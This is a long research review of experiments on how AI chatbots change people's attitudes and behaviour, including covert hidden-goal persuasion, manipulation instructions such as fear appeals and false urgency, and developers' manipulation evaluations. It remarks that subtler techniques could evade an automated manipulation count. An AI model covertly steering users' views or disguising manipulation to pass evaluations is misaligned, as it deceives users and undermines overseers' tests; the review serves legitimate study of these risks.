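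Zhu and colleagues also had the chatbot try to win a debate with some participants, using openings such as "No offense, but...", and look for common ground with others. They predicted that the combative version would backfire on people defending their own view, but found no significant difference. So mild combativeness seems safe, at least compared with the tirades in Velez and Liu's experiments. The change in feelings towards opponents had disappeared by a second session two weeks later, when participants discussed a different issue.

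### Why counting changed minds misses this

An experimenter who records only whether people changed sides would miss most of these effects. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly divided on a policy, and each of them talks to a chatbot that agrees with whatever they think. The table applies the effects that Rathje and colleagues found to invented starting points:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating among 500 supporters | 70 | 72.7 |
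| Average rating among 500 opponents | 30 | 27.3 |
| Average rating overall | 50 | 50 |
| Number of supporters | 500 | 500 |
| Average certainty (0 to 100) | 60 | 64 |

Nobody has changed sides, and the overall average is the same because the two camps moved in opposite directions. To see the effect, a researcher has to measure how far each person is from the midpoint and how certain they are.

Tests in which an AI argues against people's views can also miss those views getting stronger, since people may become surer of a view after resisting an argument against it, as in Tormala and Petty's experiment. Asking people how certain they are may not reveal this either, because those who feel strongly often start at the top of the certainty scale. Velez and Liu's questions about speaking out and making sacrifices leave more room for an increase to show.

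A more direct test would measure resistance to persuasion. Researchers could randomly assign people to discuss either an issue or something neutral with an agreeable chatbot, then show everyone the same good argument against their view on the issue a week later. If the people whose chatbot had agreed with them on the issue changed their views less, the chatbot would have strengthened their attitudes, regardless of any ratings they gave in between.

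People should become more certain when they receive good evidence, so greater certainty isn't always a harm. Researchers could distinguish this from empty reassurance by asking questions with known answers, as some of Conlon and Schwardmann's were, and comparing people who start out right with people who start out wrong. A chatbot that gives useful evidence should make the first group more confident and the second group less confident. If it raises both groups' confidence equally, it is only reassuring them.

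## How much of the measured change lasts, alters behaviour and occurs in ordinary use?

Most of the effects described so far come from ratings people gave minutes after a conversation that researchers had paid them to have. To have influence outside a survey, an AI has to reach people who haven't agreed to discuss the subject, and any change in their views has to last until they vote, buy or donate. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI can change what people do as well as how they answer a survey, but that most of the attitude change fades within months and an AI that argues only in passing has very little effect.

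### How much is left after ten months?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had discussed UK policies with AI or human persuaders, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. The median gap since the conversation was ten months. The table shows effects in percentage points compared with a neutral conversation, for the same people at both times:

| | Straight after | At follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
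|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

After ten months, about 85% of AI's effect had disappeared. The remainder suggests that some people's attitudes really changed, because people who had only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear would probably not still be doing so by then.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect faded faster than that of human persuaders, although their estimate for humans is too imprecise to show which effect faded faster. They had thought AI's might, because its long, quick messages give people little time to think of objections, and attitudes formed without much thought tend to be less stable. They hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and about a third of the original participants didn't return. Return rates were similar for people who had talked to AI and to humans, so dropout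 probably doesn't explain AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points.

Earlier follow-ups ran for one or two months, which is too short to show how much of an effect will last. In an experiment from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. These two measurements would fit an effect that loses the same share of what is left every five weeks, falling below 1 point after 15 weeks and to practically zero after ten months. They would fit equally well if some people changed back quickly and the rest kept their new opinion, which would leave the effect at 5 points after ten months. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found a drop in conspiracy beliefs that was still there after two months, but that doesn't show that it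 would last for ten.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, took more measurements during a pilot for their main experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions, either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The two groups differed by 0.17 SD at first and 0.10 SD three weeks later. Between five and eight weeks the difference stayed at 0.06 to 0.08 SD, and a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that over a third of the effect was permanent. By the last survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended, it was 0.03 SD and no longer clearly different from zero. (The final drop could itself be chance.)

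Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes at the start and end of the ten months but not in between, so nobody knows whether most of the effect disappeared in the first fortnight or the fifth month. The timing matters a lot to a campaign that talks to voters three weeks before an election.

### Does an AI that changes attitudes also change what people do?

Fading matters less for one-off actions. A signature on a petition counts even if the signer changes their mind a month later.

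Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A control group discussed something neutral instead. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

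Conversations with the AI, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also led participants to give the organisation an extra 4.9% of a bonus they had earned. Participants could raise more for the organisation by clicking a button up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked 2.3 more times, but this effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

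The researchers then compared effects on attitudes with effects on behaviour. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the AI, which combined five models with three kinds of persuasion instructions. The correlation between how much a version raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

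These correlations don't prove that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not people, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

There is better evidence from one particular instruction, which told the AI to give people facts about the issue. In the first experiment it raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a random selection of other persuasive instructions, but it raised signing by about the same amount as they did (12 points against 13). In the second it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures:

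| Strategy in the second experiment | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| Let the AI combine all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Help people plan when and how they will act | 21.2 |
| Lead people through a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

All eight strategies worked, but the choice of strategy had less effect on signing than on attitudes, where effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD. So the finding that AI persuades by supplying many facts may hold for opinions but not for actions. Consistent with this, the versions from which participants said they had learned the most changed attitudes the most (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment) but produced no more signatures than the others.

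The two effects also seem to occur in different people. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. A check suggested that this difference wasn't just because supporters had little room to move up the attitude scale.

This complicates the idea that strong attitudes protect people from persuasive AI. Someone who has cared about animal welfare for years will be hard to turn against it, but needs little persuasion to sign a petition for better treatment of pigs. An attitude scale would record no change in her, although the AI had changed her behaviour. The researchers measured only whether people already agreed, not how strongly, so it remains to be tested whether the most committed supporters are also the easiest to mobilise. Signing a petition also takes very little effort, so the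 results may not apply to voting or getting vaccinated.

### Raising money against professionals

The donation experiment in the AI versus expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, whom the researchers paid £140 an hour. The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity because the firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

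After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each of 2,888 participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave more.

It is less clear why the AI did better. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques, including some it had no instructions to use. This suggests that people who felt convinced gave high marks for everything. The canvassers also had to work by text, so participants could not see or hear them. Participants were deciding whether to give away a bonus they had just received, which is easier to part with than money from their own bank account.

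About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The difference between them was 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval of −2.2 to 5.0, which rules out an advantage close to the original 14.7 pence. This would be a disappointing result for a charity that depends on monthly giving, but a fraudster might need only the first payment.

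### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in passing

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about a chosen subject. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to promote a policy while people used it for their own purposes.

They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. Participants could bring over their preferences from another chatbot, and used the service for four weeks so that it became familiar. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, from August to September 2026:

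- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** The chatbot argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.
- **One overt conversation (632 people).** The chatbot behaved normally for eight weeks. In the final survey, these participants had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.
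- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot behaved normally throughout, and the conversation in the final survey was about autumn.

Participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. Basic income was meant to be an easy target because few Americans have firm views about it, it has supporters in both parties, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
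|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same change on a 5-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in share taking the AI's side on a payment of $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It was significant on the preregistered one-sided test, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.07 SD. The 1-point change in support is even less certain (−1.6 to 3.7). Weekly surveys detected no effect at any point and showed no clear sign of one building up.

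### Why was the covert effect so small?

Many people hardly encountered the arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. But some mentions didn't argue for the assigned side. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to encounter at least one real argument against their view.

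If the instructions affected only those people, who were 51% of the group, the average effect of 0.034 SD implies an effect on them of 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD. This is about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect of 0.36 SD. Lack of exposure could explain the whole difference only if about 9% of the group (0.034 / 0.36) had encountered the arguments.

The arguments were also much shorter. Sentences mentioning basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in overt conversations. Someone who asks for help with a household budget and reads two sentences about basic income has no particular reason to think about them, and gives the chatbot no objections to answer.

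Fading explains some of the remaining gap between the overt and covert groups. People in the overt group answered the questions immediately, while people in the covert group might last have read about basic income weeks before. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey that gave the chatbot a chance to raise the subject. The effect among them was 0.10 SD, or 0.14 SD after correcting for exposure, about two fifths of the overt effect. The researchers didn't assign people to have these conversations, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

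The chatbot's abilities don't seem to explain the smaller effect in the main experiment. In a separate test on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, one overt conversation about basic income changed attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. In the social media pilot, where the instructions were secret but participants were paid to discuss the subject, the effect was five times as large as in the main experiment.

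Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure didn't produce more persuasion, but their evidence for this is weak. They used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade each person. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's attitudes changed no more than the second's. Even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which is too little for the experiment to detect.

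### Whose views on basic income changed?

Because the AI always argued against participants' existing views, even participants at the ends of the scale had plenty of room to move towards its position.

| Position before the experiment | Covert persuasion (SD) | One overt conversation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents, who heard arguments for basic income | 0.057 | 0.22 |
| Supporters, who heard arguments against it | 0.022 | 0.42 |

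The overt conversation moved supporters almost twice as far as opponents. Perhaps many supporters liked the idea without having thought about its cost. The covert version did slightly better with opponents, but it also brought up basic income more often when arguing for it, because arguments in favour were easier to fit naturally into a conversation.

Social judgment theory predicts that people who started further from the middle of the scale would move less, because the AI argued for a position further from their own. In the overt conversation, the effect was about 0.08 SD smaller for each point a person started from the midpoint of the 5-point scale, or about 0.16 SD smaller at either end than in the middle. This fits the theory, but the result was only just significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded people who started neutral. The covert effect didn't vary with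 distance, though it was so small that a difference would have been hard to detect. The researchers hadn't planned any of these analyses in advance.

### Was the experiment too easy or too hard for the AI?

Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. People are easy to persuade on the subject it used, participants had a financial reason to keep talking, and the researchers added openings to the home page when there were too few. On abortion or immigration, there would have been fewer openings (0.04% and 0.3% of conversations concerned them) and participants would probably have been harder to persuade.

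Other features of the study limited the AI's influence. A determined company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, have it cite slanted sources, or let it argue at greater length. The company would have years, not weeks, to earn its users' trust. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content.

A more forceful chatbot might put off its users. People found even the restrained version slightly more biased than the normal one (by 0.12 SD), and it seemed slightly more as if it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the control group trusted the normal version, and they sent about as many messages, perhaps because they were paid to take part. This experiment therefore doesn't show that customers would leave.

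The researchers planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. It is therefore still unknown whether repeated hints produce a more lasting change than one long conversation.

### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because everyone in them receives the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* combines both steps in one figure, the cost of reaching a person divided by the chance that reaching them changes their mind.

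The researchers estimated the cost of persuading a voter by dividing the cost of a conversation by the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks. To measure the cost of a conversation, they spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements to get people to talk to a chatbot. This produced 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the AI, so the cost per persuaded voter is $3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74. Offering people $1 to take part was cheaper, and recruiting them on Prolific was cheaper still.

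For comparison, they estimated the cost of online video advertisements, at 5 cents per viewing. People pay less attention to advertisements at home than in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest answer, 1%. It makes no such reduction for chatbots. The last column shows what happens if both keep 14% of their effect:

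| Method | Cost per contact | Cost per persuaded voter, as published | If both keep 14% of their effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from social media | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, users paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, users from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends entirely on reducing its measured effect by less than that of advertisements. Even if chatbots keep their full effect, advertisements are cheaper as long as they keep more than about 2% of theirs. Some difference is reasonable, since someone who replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention. But the people who answered the social media advertisements engaged less than the Prolific participants in whom the 5-point effect was measured. The calculation also counts a person who changes her mind about college tuition as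 a persuaded voter, although she may vote as before.

Reaching many people is harder still. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to yield about 5,500 persuaded voters. Showing the social media advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000.

AI has become more persuasive since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 12,988 participants. On college tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5, whereas the older models had only matched the videos. But an AI that is one and a half times as persuasive reduces the cost per voter by only a third, from $74 to about $49, and does not get more people to start a conversation.

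### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Chen and colleagues warn that people increasingly treat AI as an authority on politics, so anyone who gained control of a popular system could run a mass persuasion campaign. Eight months later, the basic income experiment tested something close to this and found very little effect. (Joshua Kalla is an author of both papers.) Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk. Simon had argued much the same in September 2026, saying that the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention.

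Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that persuasiveness in studies doesn't translate to the real world at all. In the 2026 US midterm elections, Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and lost badly. Effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing to the Republicans, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used AI to text with voters, 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people per 100,000 voters.

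The text-message figures are good evidence that few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot. We can learn much less from the election result, because it involved advertisements made with AI, while the experiments tested conversations. A polling error of four points would also hide a swing of half a point. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for such studies probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, but AI has also changed volunteers' views on political issues they named as important to them.

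Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in the real world yet. He adds that its true persuasive ability is surprisingly hard to know, partly because persuasion also includes building relationships and capturing attention, which a single conversation about a policy doesn't test.

Velez and colleagues themselves offer the main reply to the sceptics, which is that small effects can decide close elections and people are using AI for more and more things. Suppose 10 million people vote on a proposal, and 3 million of them use a chatbot that quietly favours it. An effect of 1 percentage point would turn 30,000 of them from opponents into supporters, changing the margin by 60,000 votes, or 0.6% of the total. That could decide a very close vote. However, the true effect could easily be zero, and the 1-point estimate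 comes from an issue on which few people had firm views. The effect would probably be smaller in a race between two well-known candidates.

The argument about growing use is more convincing, because people sometimes bring up politics themselves. According to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. These shares are small, but if a service handles 500 million conversations a week, 0.01% of them is 50,000 requests.

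Velez and colleagues expect the people who ask such questions to be politically engaged and therefore hard to persuade. This is plausible for a presidential race, but less so for a voter who is filling in her ballot and asks a chatbot what it would do about a measure she has never heard of. She started the conversation and has no settled view, and the effect only needs to last until she posts her ballot. For her, the large effects found in survey experiments may be a better guide than the 0.034 SD found in the field.

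## Do manipulation evaluations test the attitudes most at risk?

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and some now test for manipulation. A model's score depends heavily on which attitudes the testers choose. Many tests use issues on which people change their minds fairly easily, and few record how strongly participants hold their views. It is therefore hard to judge from a score how well a model could manipulate voters, savers or patients in general.

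### How developers and governments approach manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. In the updated *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, enough that it could reasonably add to severe harm. The company would then have to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model. It calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

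Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK that tested whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached this threshold. Some participants talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The results were not near the level that would trigger an alert. The company's account of the result gives no figure for that level, so outsiders can't tell how much more persuasive a model would have to be to reach it.

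By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025, leaving it to other measures such as the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute helped run the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, note that EU rules define such manipulation mainly by the harm it causes. They argue that developers should also measure how often a model tries to manipulate people because, before release, developers can observe a model's behaviour much more reliably than its consequences.

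Some tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. These results don't show whether the model's arguments would convince anyone.

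### DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested both attempts and effects. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 3,749 participants in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each study concerned one of three domains:

- **Public policy.** Participants rated a national policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid in the US or a single minimum wage in India. Later they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus.
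- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Later they could ask to see an adviser and stake real bonus money on their choice.
- **Health.** They chose between a fast-acting food supplement with side effects and a gentler, slower one. Later they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

After giving a first rating, a third of the participants read six cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In half of these conversations, Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and blaming another group. In the other half, it had instructions not to deceive people or invent information.

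The table shows the percentage of people who responded in each way, calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" applies to people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the AI. "Became surer" applies to everyone else and means that they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
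| **Public policy** | | | |
| Changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Became surer | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Became surer | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Staked bonus money | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| **Health** | | | |
| Changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Became surer | 58 | 50 | 59 |
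| Asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The odds of changing sides with the manipulative AI were 3.4 times those with the cards in finance, 2.1 times in public policy and 1.4 times in health. This fits the earlier prediction that AI should have a large effect on choices that people care about but know little about.

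But the ranking depends partly on the cards. In health, the cards quoted supposed users of the supplements and were unusually persuasive, which left less for the AI to add. The manipulative AI got more people to change sides in health (55%) than in public policy (49%). Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards on medical topics. The cards were one-sided too, so the study measures how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Its results therefore aren't comparable with effects measured against a neutral conversation.

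The study also provides little evidence about strong attitudes. The funds and supplements were fictional, so nobody had an existing opinion of them, although people may have had firm views about risk. Some of the policies are contested, but participants only rated their position, not how important the issue was to them or how certain they were. Counting people who change sides also gives extra weight to small movements near the middle of the scale.

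### Did the manipulative techniques matter?

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's messages contained at least one of the eight manipulative techniques when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Across all three domains, the instruction made a clear difference on only three of the twelve measures: whether people became surer in finance, and both belief measures in health.

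This suggests that the techniques added little on most measures, but it doesn't show that the remaining influence was legitimate. Both versions hid their goal, and participants in the finance and health studies believed they were trying out an advice service. Some may have trusted the AI because they thought it was neutral, and the study had no comparison group that knew the AI's goal.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely in conversations that blamed other groups or cast doubt on outside sources. These are only correlations. For example, an AI may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

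A language model did the counting, with 94.8% accuracy on clear examples but only 57.3% on a set of borderline ones, on which people often disagreed too. A developer could therefore improve a model's manipulation score just by making its techniques subtler.

Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy studies, participants in India were less likely to become surer of their view but more likely to act. A test in one country may therefore give a wrong estimate of the risk in another, even when the topic is similar.

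### Which model is the most persuasive?

In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. The benchmark covered only two issues, a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The first of its two experiments compared AI with campaign videos. In the second, with 6,157 people, each AI argued against the participant's existing view.

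The table shows how much each model in the second experiment raised the share of people on its side, in percentage points. The AI received instructions either simply to persuade or to use information.

| | Overall | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it | Simple instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
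| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. Chen and colleagues infer that a model's persuasiveness carries over from one issue to another. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to rank models, but two familiar issues are a small basis for it. (Developers have released newer models since.)

Persuasiveness depended more on whether a model argued for or against a policy than on which model was used. Claude was about 1.6 times as persuasive as Grok overall, but every model was roughly twice as persuasive when it argued for a policy as when it argued against one. The audiences also differed, because only opponents heard the case for a policy and only supporters heard the case against it. A developer who tested only arguments for policies could therefore report about twice the risk of one who tested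 only arguments against them, even with the same model.

Instructions can change the ranking of models too. GPT-5 had the largest effect with simple instructions and the smallest with instructions to use information, though standard errors of about 2 to 5 points make the exact order uncertain. A safety test should arguably judge each model with the instructions that make it more persuasive, and on that basis GPT-5 and Claude are level at about 20 points.

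The benchmark measured opinions immediately after the conversation, with no follow-up or measure of behaviour. It is therefore more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for estimating how many votes a model would change.

### How researchers choose the issues

Anthropic's 2024 study *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* mostly used topics on which people were less likely to have hardened views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration. That made sense, because researchers can't compare models if none of them changes anyone's mind. But scores on such topics don't measure how persuasive a model is in general.

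Later researchers have sometimes selected issues for persuadability even more directly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested warning labels on 60 issues that had shown relatively large effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. This suited their purpose, since a label can only reduce an effect that exists. Without a label, support rose by 12.6 points during the conversation. They state that their results apply to issues on which AI persuasion occurs.

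In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) picked ten topics on which an earlier study had found the most opinion change. They call the topics divisive, and some are, such as adding judges to the US Supreme Court. Others, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, are unlikely to matter to many people's sense of identity. They also trained models to be more persuasive using arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, which covered topics on which people's views were less settled.

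Selecting persuadable topics doesn't guarantee a large effect. In that experiment, with 835 participants, texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. One possible reason is that participants read texts instead of having a conversation. Another is regression to the mean, because some of the large changes in the earlier study were probably due to chance.

Some studies have tested strongly held attitudes. Velez and Liu asked people to name the issues they cared about most, and the conspiracy trials recruited people who already believed a conspiracy theory. But these were studies of particular questions about persuasion, not standard tests that developers run on each new model.

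### From a test score to a population

Suppose that a model moves weakly held views by 14 points and strongly held views by 4. A test that includes only weakly held views gives a score of 14. If 20% of the population holds weak views on an issue and everyone talks to the model, the average effect is:

0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 2.8 + 3.2 = 6 points

The same model gets very different averages on different issues:

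| Share of people with weak views | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 20% | 6 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 100% | 14 |

A famous moral controversy might be near the top of the table, and an obscure ballot measure near the bottom. The test score would be a fair estimate for the ballot measure, but more than twice the true figure for an issue on which only 20% of people hold weak views.

These figures fall further because not everyone talks to an AI about a given issue, and the share who do may differ between the groups. If half of the people with strong views discuss the issue with the model but only a tenth of those with weak views do, the average effect falls from 6 points to 0.2 × 0.1 × 14 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 ≈ 1.9 points. Multiplying 6 by the overall exposure rate of 42% would give 2.5, which is too high because, in this example, the people who are easier to persuade are less likely to discuss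 the issue with the model.

Issue selection can also make a test rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model moves weak views by 12 points and strong ones by 8. It scores lower than the first on the test, but its average effect in the population with 20% weak views is larger, at 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.8 points. A developer who relied on the test would release the more influential model with fewer safeguards. Nobody knows how often real models differ in this way, because tests rarely report effects separately for weak and strong views.

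### What would a better test record?

With a few more measurements, testers could work out what a score implies for different groups of people:

| What to record | How | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Latitudes | Ask which of several positions people accept, reject or leave unmarked | Separates an open-minded opponent from one who rejects every alternative |
| Importance | Ask how much people care, and whether for their values or for the outcome | The two kinds of involvement can have opposite effects on persuasion |
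| Certainty | Ask how sure people are before and after | Shows views that become stronger or weaker without changing position |
| Behaviour | Offer a real petition, donation or purchase | An AI can change what people do without changing their attitude |
| Persistence | Repeat the questions weeks and months later | Most of an effect may have disappeared by the time of a vote |
| Exposure | Observe how often the subject comes up in ordinary use | Converts an effect per conversation into one for a population |
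| Deception | Check the AI's claims and tell some participants its goal | Helps to separate manipulation from persuasion |

Akbulut and colleagues already measure behaviour and count manipulative techniques. Adding questions about importance and certainty would take participants only a minute or two. Measuring latitudes would take longer, because researchers have to write a range of positions for each issue. These questions might make people think about the issue and become firmer in their views before the AI says anything. Researchers could ask them a week earlier, or ask a random half of participants and check whether the other half are easier to persuade.

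All these measurements together wouldn't fully settle whether an influence was legitimate. *DeliberationBench* adds a check by using deliberative polls as a standard. On average, conversations with ordinary AI models shifted opinions on 65 proposals in broadly the same directions as the polls had. But the polls also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a scale from 0 to 10, and the AI conversations didn't. A chatbot could also use false claims to push people in the same direction as the polls, so testers would still need to check what it told them.

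### Cost, ethics and the worst case

A common objection to testing strong attitudes is that it costs too much. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect. For an effect of 14 points, they need about 50 people who talk to the AI and 50 who don't. For an effect of 4 points, they need about 610 in each group. Adjusting for people's initial ratings reduces both numbers. Repeating the larger test on every version of a model would be expensive, but DeepMind has already run studies with thousands of people. A developer could run a short test on each version and a larger one before a major release.

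Ethics is a harder constraint because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't cause real harm just to measure it. They invented the charities, funds and supplements in their study, and afterwards participants had to watch a video explaining the deception and pass a quiz on it. That works for a fictional sleeping aid, but it's less clear that a debriefing could undo the damage if an AI had persuaded someone to distrust their doctor or leave their church. Researchers can reduce the danger by trying to change strong attitudes in a harmless direction, for example by arguing against a conspiracy theory. But people may defend a belief differently against true evidence than against lies.

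Safety testers also have a good reason to start with weakly held views, because they want to know the worst case. If a model barely changes even those views, there is little need to test it on firmly held ones. In the earlier example, the test score of 14 is higher than the effect in any mixed population, so it works as an upper limit on attitude change.

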